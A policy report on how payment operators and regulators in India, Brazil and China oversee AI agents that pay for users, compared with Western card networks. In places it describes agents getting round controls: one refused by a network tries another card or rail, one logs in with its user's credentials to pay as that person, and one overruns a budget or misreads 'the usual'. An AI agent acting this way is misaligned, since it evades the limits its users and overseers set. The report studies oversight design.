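# Overseeing AI agents through super-apps and national instant-payment systems: WeChat, UPI and Pix

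## How WeChat, UPI and Pix work, and where AI agents meet them

WeChat, UPI and Pix handle many of the everyday payments in China, India and Brazil. WeChat, run by the Chinese company Tencent, is a super-app, a single app that combines messaging, payments and many outside services. UPI, the Unified Payments Interface, is India's instant-payment system. It moves money between accounts at different banks within seconds, at any hour. Pix, which Brazil's central bank launched in November 2020, does the same in Brazil.

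People mostly use WeChat, UPI and Pix by tapping a screen or scanning a code, and software has begun to take over part of that work. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, using tools and services, with little human direction. An agent payment is a payment that an agent starts for a person, whether or not the person approves it. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) describe a shift from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay", in which a person sets a goal and some limits, and the software decides when, where and how much to pay. They say adoption is at an early stage and most products so far help people find and compare goods.

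An agent that shops or books must at some point make a payment, which is an attractive place to oversee it. The language models inside agents choose each next piece of text by sampling from probabilities, as Davidovic and Tourpe explain, so the same instruction can lead to different actions. Payment systems follow fixed rules and reject orders that break them. An overseer who cannot predict what an agent will try to buy can therefore still set rules for the payment. A few operators control this step in China, India and Brazil, while in most Western countries control is split among card networks, banks, payment processors, websites and AI companies. The question is whether concentrated control makes agents easier or harder to monitor, constrain and audit.

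A chokepoint here is a point that transactions must pass through and where one body can see, refuse or stop them. A large market share isn't enough to create one, because an agent that is refused will use another payment route if it can. The operator also has to see the relevant details, and for an agent's purchases, the items may matter as much as the amount. Finally, the operator has to be able to refuse the transaction before the money is gone. UPI, Pix and WeChat each fall short on a different one of these conditions.

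### UPI: one switch, two big apps

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a bank-owned company, operates UPI. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, regulates it. The customer's money stays in ordinary bank accounts, not with NPCI or the RBI. The customer uses an app, such as PhonePe or Google Pay, that works through a partner bank.

When someone pays a shop through UPI, the app sends the order to its partner bank, which passes it to NPCI. NPCI asks the customer's bank to check the PIN and debit the account, then has the shop's bank credit the shop. Although the apps compete for customers and the banks for deposits, payments between banks go through NPCI's switch.

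IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026), a news-agency report on NPCI's data, gives 24.72 billion UPI payments worth ₹31.13 trillion for November 2026, or about 824 million a day, down from 25.47 billion payments in October. UPI made up 86.7 per cent of all Indian payments by number in the first half of 2026, but only 9.6 per cent by value, according to IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026), which draws on an RBI report. The average UPI payment was ₹1,297. More than two-thirds of the total value went through RTGS, a separate system for large transfers. UPI is therefore the right place to oversee shopping agents. An agent that manages a company's cash would more likely use RTGS, and those payments would not appear in UPI's records.

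In India, the market for payment apps is also concentrated. PhonePe and Google Pay together held 77 per cent of UPI in October 2026, down from 85.1 per cent two years earlier, as Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026) reports. Each is still above the 30 per cent cap it must meet by 31 December. Most customers approve payments in these two companies' apps, so an agent paying over UPI will usually need the companies' cooperation or a way to bypass their apps.

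### Pix: the central bank as rule-maker and operator

Brazil's central bank, Banco Central do Brasil, does more of the work itself. It writes the Pix rules and runs both shared systems: a settlement system, which moves money between institutions, and a directory of payment keys. A Pix key is a phone number, tax number, e-mail address or random code that stands in for a bank account. When a customer pays by key, their bank looks it up in the directory, the customer checks the details and confirms with a password or fingerprint, and the bank sends the order to the settlement system. Separate departments of the central bank regulate Pix and operate the settlement system, according to its annual report on that system, *Relatório Anual do Sistema de Pagamentos Instantâneos*.

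Brazilians made 79.8 billion Pix payments worth R$35.3 trillion in 2025, according to the *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025), the management report of Banco Central do Brasil, the country's central bank. In December alone, 148 million people, about 86 per cent of adults, sent or received one. Payments from people to businesses rose from 6 per cent of Pix payments in 2020 to 43 per cent in 2025. Pix began as a way to send money to friends and relatives, but it is now also a common way to pay shops, which an AI agent must be able to do to shop for its user.

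Most Pix payments pass through the central bank's settlement system. The exceptions are payments between accounts at the same institution, which that institution settles on its own books. Based on the two reports, roughly 9 per cent of payments were settled this way in December 2025, when Brazilians made 7.8 billion Pix payments and 7.10 billion went through the settlement system. By value, the share outside the system was about 16 per cent for the year, since R$29.6 trillion of the R$35.3 trillion total went through it. The directory also misses some 12 per cent of payments, because the payer types in the payee's account details by hand and there is no key to look up. The central bank can still bind the institutions that handle all these payments through its rules, but it cannot always stop such a payment as it happens.

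The central bank also can't always see who ultimately receives a Pix payment. Some businesses, including online marketplaces, collect payments in their own accounts on behalf of the final seller. Banco Central do Brasil acknowledges that fraudsters exploit this arrangement, because it hides the final recipient and so prevents the procedure for returning stolen money from working. The bank is working on rules to make these payments traceable from end to end. Until they take effect, an agent's purchase through such a marketplace can leave a record that names only the marketplace, not the seller.

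The central bank has considerable power to block Pix payments. The directory also stores fraud marks, which every participating institution can consult. Since October 2025 it has withheld a payee's details if the payee's own institution has marked that person for fraud, and without those details the payment cannot start. The settlement system automatically rejects payments above R$15,000 from institutions that lack the central bank's authorisation or connect through an outside technology provider. *Inclusão e cidadania financeira* (Galípolo, 2026), a talk by the central bank's president, lists further measures: fines that scale with an institution's economic capacity, exclusion for the most harmful breaches, and a wait of 60 months, up from 12, before an excluded institution may apply again. Any block has to come before settlement, because a Pix is irrevocable once it settles. These powers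 apply to institutions, accounts, keys and devices, so they give an overseer no obvious way to block one misbehaving agent without also affecting its user's other payments.

Pix is far less concentrated than UPI on the customer side. It had 926 participating institutions at the end of 2025. Banco Central do Brasil measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares, which runs from near zero for many small firms to 100 per cent for a monopoly. The bank considers a score under 10 per cent low and one over 18 per cent high, and Pix stays under 10. Two apps handle 77 per cent of UPI payments, which would give UPI a score of at least 29.6 per cent, even if the two had equal shares and all their rivals were tiny (0.385² + 0.385² ≈ 0.296). The comparison is rough, since the Brazilian index counts institutions that hold accounts and the Indian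 figure counts apps that do not. Still, a Brazilian regulator who wanted every consumer app to treat agents in the same way would have to involve hundreds of institutions, while an Indian regulator could cover three-quarters of UPI payments through two companies.

Outside software can already start a Pix payment through Open Finance, Brazil's scheme for sharing bank data and services between firms. Such payments rose from 7.4 million in 2024 to 64.5 million in 2025, largely because one big company began to offer them in its digital wallet. They are still less than 0.1% of all Pix payments, but Open Finance is a natural route for agents to use. Two existing products don't require the customer to approve each payment, but neither suits a shopping agent. "Smart transfers" follow rules the customer sets, but only move money between the customer's own accounts. Pix Automático lets a business collect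 recurring charges after a single authorisation, but only at fixed intervals, such as weekly or monthly. The central bank is studying a version with no fixed interval, which would be closer to what an agent needs for irregular purchases.

### WeChat: the app, the shops and the wallet under one owner

Tencent, unlike NPCI and Brazil's central bank, runs the app people use to talk to each other and the wallet they pay with, and sets the rules for mini-programs, the small apps that outside businesses run inside WeChat. A customer can find a shop, fill a basket and pay without leaving WeChat.

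In June 2026 Tencent published guidelines for mini-program developers who want to connect to WeChat's AI, Cheng (2026) reported in the China Daily article *WeChat opens AI ecosystem to developers*. The programme was then in internal testing and required authorisation from participating developers. The first partners included the retailer JD, the delivery company Meituan and KFC China. KFC customers would order in ordinary language, and the system would find nearby restaurants. The phone maker Honor had connected its devices through an agent-to-agent protocol, a standard that lets one agent hand a task to another, and Cheng expected Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo to follow.

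Fu Weigang, the head of the SIFL Institute, told Cheng that WeChat has roughly 1.4 billion users. That figure counts users, so it isn't directly comparable with the payment counts for UPI and Pix. Fu also said that users still hesitate to let AI decide for them, and that many automated functions have yet to prove useful beyond the low prices that first drew attention to them.

Of the three operators, Tencent can see the most activity and block it at the most stages. It can keep a business out of the trial, stop its own assistant from taking an order, or decline the payment. However, agents do not have to go through WeChat. Its rival Alipay also offers payments and mini-programs, so an agent can pay through Alipay at a shop that accepts both. Another weakness is that Tencent would be policing its own assistant.

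The three systems are concentrated in different ways. WeChat is a private platform whose owner can change the terms for agents by issuing new developer guidelines. UPI is a bank-owned utility with a separate regulator. Pix is state-run, and the same institution operates and regulates it.

Davidovic and Tourpe offer a way to compare the three systems by dividing an agent payment into layers: intent, where software turns a goal into an order; authorisation, where fixed rules decide whether the order may go ahead; and settlement, where the money moves irreversibly. They propose this as a design principle and do not claim that every existing system follows it. In UPI and Pix, the central operator carries payments between banks and shares authorisation with the banks and apps, while intent is formed elsewhere. In WeChat, Tencent takes part in both intent and authorisation.

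### The fragmented stack

In the United States and much of Europe, separate companies do these jobs. For a card purchase, an AI company runs the agent, a website lists the goods, a payment processor handles the card details for the shop, a card network such as Visa carries the request, and the bank that issued the card approves or declines it. Bank transfers and digital wallets are also available, and no single body writes the rules for all these payment methods. In *Big Firms Bet on Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Payments*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, Shaffer (2025) noted that some of the largest payment firms had already launched agent products, and asked whether these would improve the US system or merely speed up innovation in an already complex one.

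The products that Davidovic and Tourpe surveyed in April 2026 give a picture of the result. Nearly every company had started from the part of the chain it already owned:

- OpenAI, with the processor Stripe, let people buy inside a ChatGPT conversation.
- Google published a shared standard for connecting shops to agents and put a checkout into its search and its Gemini assistant.
- Visa and Mastercard worked at the level of the card network, with registration and signed credentials that separate legitimate agents from malicious bots.
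- PayPal bought a company called Cymbio and offered agents its transaction records and its store of payment credentials.
- Amazon had its shopping assistant, Rufus, complete purchases on other companies' websites.

Amazon's version comes closest to WeChat, because one company supplies the assistant and runs a very large shop. Visa and Mastercard carry a large share of Western card payments, so a rule that both adopted would reach many agents at once, though not all of them. An agent whose payment is refused on one card can try another card, a wallet or a bank transfer if its user has given it access to them, and the company that refused the first attempt may never learn of the second.

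### One grocery order, followed through all four

In *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments*, an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, Seth (2026) imagines a household that tells its agent to restock the usual items and keep weekly grocery spending under ₹2,000. Suppose the agent decides the household needs rice, oil and lentils, and finds them at an online grocer for ₹640.

In India, what the household tells the agent goes to the AI company that runs it. The grocer receives the list of goods and asks for payment. In an ordinary UPI purchase, the customer then opens an app and enters a PIN. The Unified Agent Protocol, an NPCI standard that is planned but delayed, would let registered agents pay over UPI. NPCI passes the payment between the two banks and sees the recipient and the amount. An ordinary payment message does not include the list of rice, oil and lentils or the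 ₹2,000.

In Brazil, the order works much the same way. The grocer, or a marketplace acting for it, shows a payment code, the customer confirms in a bank's app or a digital wallet, and the money arrives within seconds. If the customer and the payee use the same institution, the payment doesn't go through the settlement system. If the marketplace collects the money, the payment record may not name the grocer.

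In China the household can make its request inside WeChat. Tencent's assistant passes the order to a mini-program, such as JD's, and the household pays from its WeChat wallet. Tencent then knows the request, the payee, the amount and whatever part of the basket its assistant handles. If the household uses its phone's assistant instead, the phone maker receives the request first and Tencent receives only what the phone maker passes on. If the household pays with Alipay, Tencent does not see the payment.

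In the fragmented stack, an assistant such as ChatGPT takes the user's request and helps fill the shopping basket. The shop's processor then sends a card payment through the network to the issuing bank, which sees the merchant and the amount. Each company knows its own part of the transaction well and can refuse to carry it out.

| | Who sees the request | Who sees the basket | Who sees the payee and the amount | Who can refuse |
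|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UPI** | AI company | AI company, grocer | AI company, grocer, payment app, banks, NPCI | Customer, payment app, either bank, NPCI |
| **Pix** | AI company | AI company, grocer, any marketplace in between | AI company, grocer, both institutions; the central bank if the payment crosses between institutions. The payee on record may be the marketplace | Customer, either institution, the central bank through its directory and settlement system |
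| **WeChat** | Tencent, or a phone maker first | The business behind the mini-program; Tencent, as far as its assistant handles the order | Tencent, the business | Customer, the business, Tencent at several stages |
| **Fragmented stack** | AI company | AI company, shop, sometimes the processor | AI company, shop, processor, card network, banks | Customer and each company, but only for its own part |

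The central operator receives the payee and amount in nearly every case, but it receives the user's request and the contents of the basket only in WeChat. Many of an agent's mistakes would show up in the request and the basket. Seth worries that an agent might buy a cheaper product that the household never buys, interpret "usual groceries" differently from the people who said it, or let a shopping platform steer it towards a more expensive brand. Each of these errors would end in a payment to a genuine grocer, for a plausible sum, within the spending limit. NPCI, Brazil's central bank and Visa would have no reason to object, while Tencent might at least have evidence of the error.

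An agent that falls for a fake shop is a different problem, which requires checking the payee's identity. Pix handles this well because its single directory lets every institution see the others' fraud marks. A card network can offer the same protection only for payments on its own cards.

The weekly ceiling is harder than either, because it requires adding up several purchases. The AI company can total everything its own agent buys, whatever the payment method, but can't see what other agents buy. The household's bank can total payments from the accounts it holds, and NPCI handles payments from several banks, but neither can tell which payments were for groceries bought by an agent unless someone labels them. A household with two agents from different companies, each given the same ₹2,000 instruction, could spend ₹4,000 in a week without either agent breaking its limit. If both agents paid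 over UPI, NPCI would have records of both agents' payments, among about 824 million others a day.

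## Deciding whether agents may pay at all

The household whose agent buys rice, oil and lentils might like to stop entering a PIN for every order. Somebody may have to allow software to pay without the PIN before anyone can debate spending limits or records. In a concentrated system, the operator or its regulator can refuse to allow this for the whole country.

Requiring approval before launch lets a regulator demand tests, limits and a plan for refunds while the company still needs its consent. Otherwise the regulator has to find the bad payments afterwards, trace them and try to recover money that has already moved. The regulator loses this advantage if an agent can pay with permissions that already exist, because its maker then has no reason to ask for consent. In India in 2026, the lack of regulatory clearance stopped a national standard for agent payments, but a private company had already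 launched agent payments without that standard.

### India: a launch called off the night before

NPCI had been preparing for agents for about a year. On 8 October 2025 it issued a circular that let connected devices and software pay through UPI Circle, which lets an account holder delegate payments to someone else. The law firm Khaitan & Co, in *Enabling Delegated Payments On UPI Rails* (2025), read the circular as a foundation for agent payments. An account holder could link only devices and software that NPCI had expressly authorised, and NPCI had not yet published a list when the firm wrote in November. A bank also had to assess the security of each piece of software before taking it on. Software access would start with a limited group of users, and NPCI would widen it after a successful trial. The software could pay businesses in India, but not other people or anyone abroad.

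The day after the circular, Deccan Herald's *NPCI, RazorPay roll out pilot for ChatGPT Agentic AI-powered UPI payments* (2025) reported that NPCI and the payment company Razorpay were starting a pilot of UPI payments through ChatGPT. They wanted to find out how agents could complete purchases by themselves while the user stayed in control.

The Unified Agent Protocol (UAP) was meant to turn such trials into a national service. It had been reported by 9 July 2026, when Vision IAS, a company that coaches civil-service candidates, published a news summary titled *India may allow agentic AI-led UPI transactions under new NPCI protocol* (2026). According to Outlook Business' *India Plans AI-Powered UPI Payments Framework Through Unified Agent Protocol*, NPCI wanted to authenticate agents and define what each was allowed to do, without altering the existing payment infrastructure. UPI's existing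 checks cover a person and their device. When an agent is involved, the system also has to establish whether the agent is legitimate, what it is authorised to do and who is responsible if it exceeds that authority.

On 1 September three unnamed sources told Reuters that the framework would let agents make small payments without approval for each one. Reuters' *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026) expected NPCI to unveil it the following week at the Global Fintech Fest in Mumbai. Apetrei (2026), in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*, summarised the plan in more detail:

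- Agents would probably begin with frequent, cheap purchases such as groceries. Later they might respond to sale offers or buy investments at a set price.
- The protocol would build on UPI Circle and on Reserve Pay, which sets aside money in a customer's account for several later payments.
- Merchants would connect directly to NPCI's infrastructure, and customers would set rules for when and how much an agent could pay.
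- NPCI would build in spending limits, identity checks and audit trails. It also planned a framework for liability, but the sources gave no details.

The launch was due on Thursday, 10 September, but late on Wednesday NPCI told the payments industry that it had been called off. Five people aware of the decision said NPCI was still waiting for clearance from the RBI, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). Two of them expected NPCI to spend the next few months resolving concerns and then seek approval again.

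The concerns were user protection, liability when agents go wrong, and governance standards for a technology that is still changing. NPCI's engineers could not fix all of these problems. One of the five people pointed out that existing regulations assume a human user, and that the industry needs enforceable guidelines once agents initiate and authorise payments. NPCI can build a register of agents, but the RBI regulates the banks and decides what they owe customers after an unauthorised payment. So the RBI may have to write some rules itself before it can approve the protocol.

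This account depends on unnamed people, and NPCI did not answer the newspaper's questions. It is good evidence that UPI's operator could not launch without the regulator, but much weaker evidence about why the RBI held back. The reason could have been a specific flaw in the design or unfinished work. A published decision with reasons would have been more useful to companies building agents, because they could have started to fix the problems themselves.

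Seven weeks later, the industry was still asking for rules. Business Standard's *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules* (2026) reported on a 27 October panel where executives from Visa, Amazon Pay and the payment company Juspay asked for clarity on authorisation, authentication and liability. Nirav Kamdar, Amazon Pay's chief technology officer, also warned against assuming that a single protocol would dominate, even in India. All three companies stand to gain from agent payments, so they support rules partly because they want to be allowed to start.

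No announcement of RBI approval or a launch had appeared by early December. That month the RBI published a speech by Swaminathan J., a deputy governor, which IANS reported in *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026). He asked whether a customer who tells an assistant to analyse a month's spending has also authorised it to buy something. He wanted institutions to establish what an agent may do, enforce those limits and give customers a way to restrict or withdraw its authority. He also said the answer was "not to resist greater autonomy". He was speaking about banks in general, not the UAP, but his remarks sound more like conditions for approval than an argument for refusal.

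### What the postponement did not stop

On 11 June 2026, three months before the planned launch of the UAP, the Indian payment company Pine Labs launched the Pine Labs Payment Protocol (P3P). In its announcement, published by FinTech BizNews as *Pine Labs Launches P3P* (2026), Pine Labs said this was the first time an AI agent in India could complete a UPI payment without human authentication.

P3P works through mandates, which are permissions a customer gives in advance for later payments. The customer approves a UPI mandate once. When the agent finds something to buy, it triggers a payment under that mandate, and the customer receives a confirmation instead of a request for a PIN. A companion service, Grantex, checks the agent's identity, enforces the spending limit and keeps a record. The customer can change or revoke the mandate at any time. According to Pine Labs' documentation, P3P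 runs only on Reserve Pay so far, with cards, wallets and other payment methods to follow.

The first live user was Gullak, an app for saving in gold. A customer can tell it to buy ₹500 of gold if the price falls below ₹16,000 per gram, approve a mandate and leave the purchase to Gullak's agent. A very simple program could follow that instruction, since the customer has already chosen the product, amount and price. We can therefore learn little from Gullak's service about how safely an agent would pay if it also had to choose the goods. The electronics chain Vijay Sales was testing a slightly more open task, in which an agent waits for a refrigerator or smartphone to reach the customer's target price. Pine Labs itself describes a far broader role for an agent that "browses, selects, negotiates, and pays".

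Pine Labs could do all this without the UAP because UPI already had mandates, which let a customer approve payments in advance up to a set amount. A mandate may be less safe when a language model triggers the payment than when a fixed schedule does, but it limits the amount in the same way. When Business Standard reported the postponement in September, it still listed P3P among the available agent protocols.

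The postponement did keep agent payments much smaller in scale. Under P3P, an agent can pay only businesses that have connected to Pine Labs. The UAP would have offered a common route across all of UPI. It would probably have brought in many more agents, including some that choose between products. An error in its design could also have affected customers of every bank.

But the postponement also delayed the protocol's safeguards. India still has no common register of agents on UPI and no liability framework for them, so customers who use P3P rely on the checks that Pine Labs and Grantex have built. If the UAP is safer than the private services operating without it, each month of delay does harm as well as good. The harm is probably small while agents are buying ₹500 of gold, but it will grow if more companies follow Pine Labs before the RBI decides.

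NPCI and the RBI could narrow this gap without approving the UAP. For example, NPCI could require companies to declare when an AI agent triggers a payment under a mandate, or limit which kinds of agent may do so. It already set such a limit for UPI Circle in an October 2025 circular that allowed only authorised software. Either rule would have to cover the old permissions as well as the new protocol.

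Agents could also pay by card. Visa and Mastercard are developing agent payments for India, and Mastercard had already completed a test purchase in New Delhi, according to Apetrei. NPCI is preparing an agent protocol for RuPay, its domestic card network, but has no authority over Visa's or Mastercard's protocols. The RBI regulates all three networks. India's broad power to approve or refuse agent payments therefore comes more from having one payments regulator than from having one central switch.

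Even the RBI cannot refuse an agent whose maker never applies for approval. The agent might log in with its user's credentials and pay as if it were that person. Swaminathan asked how a bank's monitoring could tell that payment from one the customer intended.

### China: test, report, then launch

In China, companies introduced agent payments before the rules for them arrived. BNE Intellinews' *China’s Alipay Launches AI Pay for Autonomous Agents* described a service that lets an agent buy and pay once its user has switched the function on by voice command and passed an identity check. By October 2026, Economic Daily's *拧紧智能体支付应用“安全阀”*, an article on safeguards for agent payments, described getting a cinema ticket and an iced coffee with one spoken sentence as part of daily life.

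Zhang (2026) reported in the newspaper National Business Daily (*严防越权支付行为，探索建立KYA机制！智能体支付应用自律公约正式出台*) that some payment companies had told the Payment and Clearing Association of China, the industry's state-backed body, that they had begun trials of agent payments but had no common standards to follow. On 24 August the association issued a convention on these payments, which it had drafted with its members under the guidance of the People's Bank of China, the central bank. Caixin's *China Pioneers 'Know Your Agent' Rules for AI Payments* (2026) called it the country's first set of industry guidelines for agent payments.

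The association divides the development of agent payments into three stages. The examples here apply them to the grocery order:

1. **Agent-assisted payment.** The agent fills the basket, and the household confirms the payment.
2. **Autonomous payment under preset conditions.** The household tells the agent to reorder rice when it runs low, up to a fixed price, and the agent pays without asking again.
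3. **Autonomous payment under broad conditions.** The household asks the agent to keep the kitchen stocked, and the agent decides what to buy, when and from whom.

A member must report to the association before it offers the public either kind of autonomous payment. In *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地*, an article for the financial news outlet Yicai, Du (2026) defines the trigger as formally opening the service to the public, so a company can run internal tests without reporting them. Before launch, the member must also evaluate whether the service works, is secure and is ethically acceptable. It must have human customer service, risk monitoring, an emergency plan and a way to roll back to the earlier arrangement if the new one fails. Rolling back the service would not by itself return money that customers had already spent.

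This duty to report is weaker than a requirement to get permission. Wu (2026), in *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, uses the Chinese term *baobei*, which means filing a report with a body rather than asking for its approval. The payment company judges its own tests. The association learns of the launch in advance and can object, and the central bank can use its powers over a licensed company if it is worried. But unlike NPCI, a company that has tested its service and filed its report does not have to wait for approval.

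The convention, however, applies more widely than the RBI's decision on the UAP. It covers members that manage accounts, process transactions, serve merchants or clear payments, whichever technical standard they use. A Chinese counterpart of Pine Labs that belonged to the association would have to report an autonomous service even if it used only existing permissions, a kind of launch that India's postponement did not cover.

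The convention also says that only licensed institutions may do the core work of managing accounts, processing transactions and settling money, and that whoever provides the payment service is responsible for its safety. Members should sort agents into high, medium and low risk based on the source of the model, the agent's permissions and its behaviour. They should also explore "know your agent" checks, set transaction limits and keep records that can settle disputes. Customers must have an easy way to switch agent payments off. Members must keep human service and other ways to pay for people who cannot or will not use an agent, and must not restrict customers' choice through exclusive deals, forced bundling or subsidised prices.

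Whether a company has a duty to report can depend on where it draws the line between assisted and autonomous payment. Alipay's service handles purchases for what BNE Intellinews calls autonomous agents, but the user states a need, confirms the order and authorises the payment. On that description it belongs in the assisted stage, where the duty to report does not apply. If Alipay later let one confirmation cover a month of orders, the service would move into the preset-conditions stage, though the screen might change only slightly. The retailer JD has published its own scale for agent payments, from L0, where a person pays, to L5, where payment is fully autonomous. It concentrates on L3, supervised autonomous payment, and L4, highly autonomous payment. A company with its own labels has some room to argue about which stage of the convention it has reached.

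The timing helps the association because companies can still build the tests into their products before launch. Wang Pengbo, an analyst at Botong Consulting, told Du that fully autonomous payment had not yet arrived on a large scale and that most services still only assisted the user. But a report filed at launch will quickly become outdated, because AI companies replace their models every few months. If a new model chooses products differently, the original tests are little evidence of how it will behave, even though the service's name and payment limits stay the same.

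The central bank evidently wants to go further. Four days after the convention came out, Caixin's *AI Agent Payment Risks Catch PBOC’s Eye* (2026) reported that the bank was urging the financial sector to establish unified rules and standards for agents in payment systems. The bank hoped to reduce risks, prevent fragmentation and secure Chinese influence over the technology abroad.

The convention is one of several layers of regulation, which differ in legal force. State Council regulations in force since May 2024 are binding law and require a non-bank company to have a central bank licence to run a payment business. The convention is self-regulation, which Wu describes as a "soft" means of building consensus. On 8 May 2026, three ministries issued Implementation Opinions on AI agents, which include tiers of decision authority for how much an agent may decide without its user. In Chinese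 administration, such opinions are policy guidance. They direct officials' work and indicate what later rules may contain, but a regulator normally needs a law or regulation as the basis for fining a company.

| | Who must comply | Before launch | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payment licensing** | Companies that run a payment business | Obtain a licence | Binding law |
| **Payment and Clearing Association's convention** | Members that offer agent payments | For autonomous payments only: test the service, prepare a rollback and file a report | Self-regulation under central bank guidance |
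| **Implementation Opinions** | No company directly; they guide officials and industry | Work out which decisions the agent may take | Policy guidance |
| **WeChat's platform rules** | Businesses with mini-programs | Pass Tencent's review | Contract with Tencent |

An AI company that supplies an agent but does no payment work can fall outside both the licensing law and the convention. The convention deals with this indirectly by requiring its members to control the risks of working with outside developers. In practice, an AI company that wants access to Alipay or WeChat Pay would have to satisfy the payment company, which is then responsible for the service.

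### Tencent's review of mini-programs

On WeChat, Tencent has the most immediate power to refuse. A business that wants to publish a mini-program must submit it to Tencent for review, along with any licences its trade requires, and must submit later versions too. Tencent can reject a submission or take down a published mini-program that breaks its rules.

A business on WeChat has to authorise access for WeChat's AI separately, so a restaurant chain can stay on WeChat and keep the assistant out. The assistant can place an order with the chain only if Tencent has admitted the chain and the chain has agreed.

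Tencent's review is stronger than the association's reporting duty, since a rejected mini-program does not appear on WeChat. The review is also routine, with its own staff and procedures, whereas the RBI had to consider a kind of payment that its rules were not written for. But Tencent mainly reviews the shop. A reviewer can check that a restaurant has a food licence and that its order button works, but cannot try every request a customer might make or every sequence in which an assistant might use the mini-program's functions. The restaurant's mini-program can work correctly even when an assistant misunderstands a request for "the usual" and buys too much food.

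Tencent owns the assistant, so there is no outside platform to carry out a similar review. If the assistant starts to pay without confirmation, the convention would require Tencent's payment business to test and report. That would bring in an outside body, but Tencent would still be assessing its own product. Tencent also has a commercial interest in which outside agents it admits, so its refusal to admit one is weaker evidence of danger than a public regulator's refusal.

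### Brazil: a licence for the company, not the agent

Brazil's central bank is in a stronger position than NPCI because it writes the Pix rules and doesn't need a separate regulator to approve them. It could set conditions for agent payments by changing those rules. For now, its approval powers are most likely to affect an AI company through the licensing of payment initiators.

A payment initiator is a company that starts a payment from a customer's account at another institution without holding the money. It works through Open Finance and needs the central bank's authorisation. An AI company that wanted its agent to start Pix payments this way could apply for a licence or work with a company that already has one. Working with a licensed partner is faster, and it leaves that partner responsible to the central bank.

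The licence covers the company and its business, and the central bank does not have to examine each agent the company later connects. A licensed initiator could start with a shopping assistant that asks for a fingerprint every time, and later connect one that chooses goods with much less supervision. This matters less as long as the customer still confirms each payment at the bank, because the customer can refuse a bad purchase.

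That protection could weaken if the central bank goes ahead with the version of Pix Automático that would let businesses collect irregular payments after a single authorisation. The change would help many services unrelated to AI, but it would also give Brazilian agents something close to the mandates that P3P uses in India. The central bank should decide whether an agent may trigger such a payment while it is writing the rules, because otherwise the first company to try it may settle the question in practice.

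### The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

In the West, an AI company can seek approval from several places. In the United States, federal and state authorities share oversight of payments, and different bodies license banks and money transmitters. In the European Union, a company that initiates payments from customers' bank accounts needs authorisation from a national regulator, and can then use that authorisation in other member states. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority authorises such companies. European and British rules also require banks to check a customer's identity with two independent factors for most electronic payments, which hinders an agent that pays on its own. But a customer who passes this check when setting up a mandate can let a merchant collect later payments without repeating it. An agent's maker could try to use that permission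 much as Pine Labs used UPI's.

These authorities can refuse a licence or punish a company that breaks the law. But none of them is in the RBI's position on the UAP, where one missing clearance stopped a common standard for India's main retail payment system. According to Reuters, leading payment companies had already launched agent frameworks in the United States, Europe, Singapore and Australia when India was preparing its own.

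The result is several standards at once. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026), the law firm's notes on a meeting in June, identifies four major ones that appeared within a year, each covering a different layer of the payment process. One is Google's Agent Payments Protocol, whose website, AP2, warns of a "fragmented and insecure ecosystem" if the industry does not agree on a common protocol. Google has an interest in that argument because it is offering such a protocol. Even so, a regulator who wanted to examine agent payments before launch would have to study several designs and how they behave together.

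Private companies can refuse agents within their own networks. Visa can decline to recognise an agent, and a bank can reject the agent's payments. On 10 September 2026, the day NPCI had planned to launch the UAP, Visa and Mastercard announced a joint project with Ant International, a payments company that grew out of Alipay's owner. They want to make it easier to identify the same agent on different networks. But Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026) states that each network will keep its own process for verifying agents and making decisions, so one network could still refuse an agent that all three recognise.

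Separate decisions limit how far a mistake can spread. If Visa approves a badly designed agent service, Mastercard and the banks can still keep it off their own systems, and regulators can compare the results. If the RBI approves a badly designed UAP, the flaw could reach every bank on UPI. A mistaken refusal would also have wider effects in India, because companies and customers would have fewer legal alternatives.

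The concentrated systems are still better for an overseer who wants to keep a risky kind of payment off the market until it has been tested. The RBI could delay a national launch by months, and China's association can require advance notice from companies that use different technologies. A Western regulator would have to persuade or compel many companies to wait together. The advantage is smallest for agents that need no new permission. A company that Visa turns away can try another network, and one that cannot use the UAP can likewise look for an existing UPI permission that covers its plans, as Pine Labs did.

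## Identifying the agent and the person it acts for

When an agent asks to pay the household's grocer ₹640, someone has to establish which agent is asking, whom it acts for, and whether that person authorised this purchase. Today's payment systems are good only at establishing whom the agent acts for.

UPI's checks on a person and their phone work because whoever enters the PIN has usually just looked at the payee and the amount, so entering it both identifies the customer and approves the payment. When an agent pays, identifying the customer no longer shows that they approved the payment. The bank still knows which household owns the account, but it can't tell from that which company's software chose the purchase or whether anyone asked for it. Card numbers and Pix accounts have the same limitation.

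Identifying the agent is also harder than identifying the person, because an agent has a supplier, a product name, an underlying model, and perhaps thousands of copies running for different customers. A bank has to tell the agent and the customer apart if it wants to block one faulty agent without blocking the customer. Some participants at the June roundtable that Clifford Chance summarised called agent identity a red herring because the law already has ways to decide who answers for software, but that argument may apply only to liability.

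### One register for the whole network

"Know your agent" (KYA) checks are modelled on the "know your customer" checks that banks run before opening an account. They would establish who supplies an agent, what it may do and which customer it serves. A careful checker would repeat them when the supplier changes the model. The procedure is still being developed, and NPCI's planned register is the most centralised version of it.

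According to 商傳媒's *印度為UPI支付引進AI代理註冊 強化金融科技監管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the register would record each approved piece of software and the company that operates it. It would start with agents on UPI and might later cover cards and bill payments. NPCI has not launched the protocol, but its reported parts suggest this sequence:

1. An AI company applies to NPCI, which verifies the company and its agent and enters both in the register.
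2. A customer links the agent to an account, probably through UPI Circle.
3. The agent identifies itself when it asks to pay. NPCI checks that it is on the register and that the customer has given it authority.
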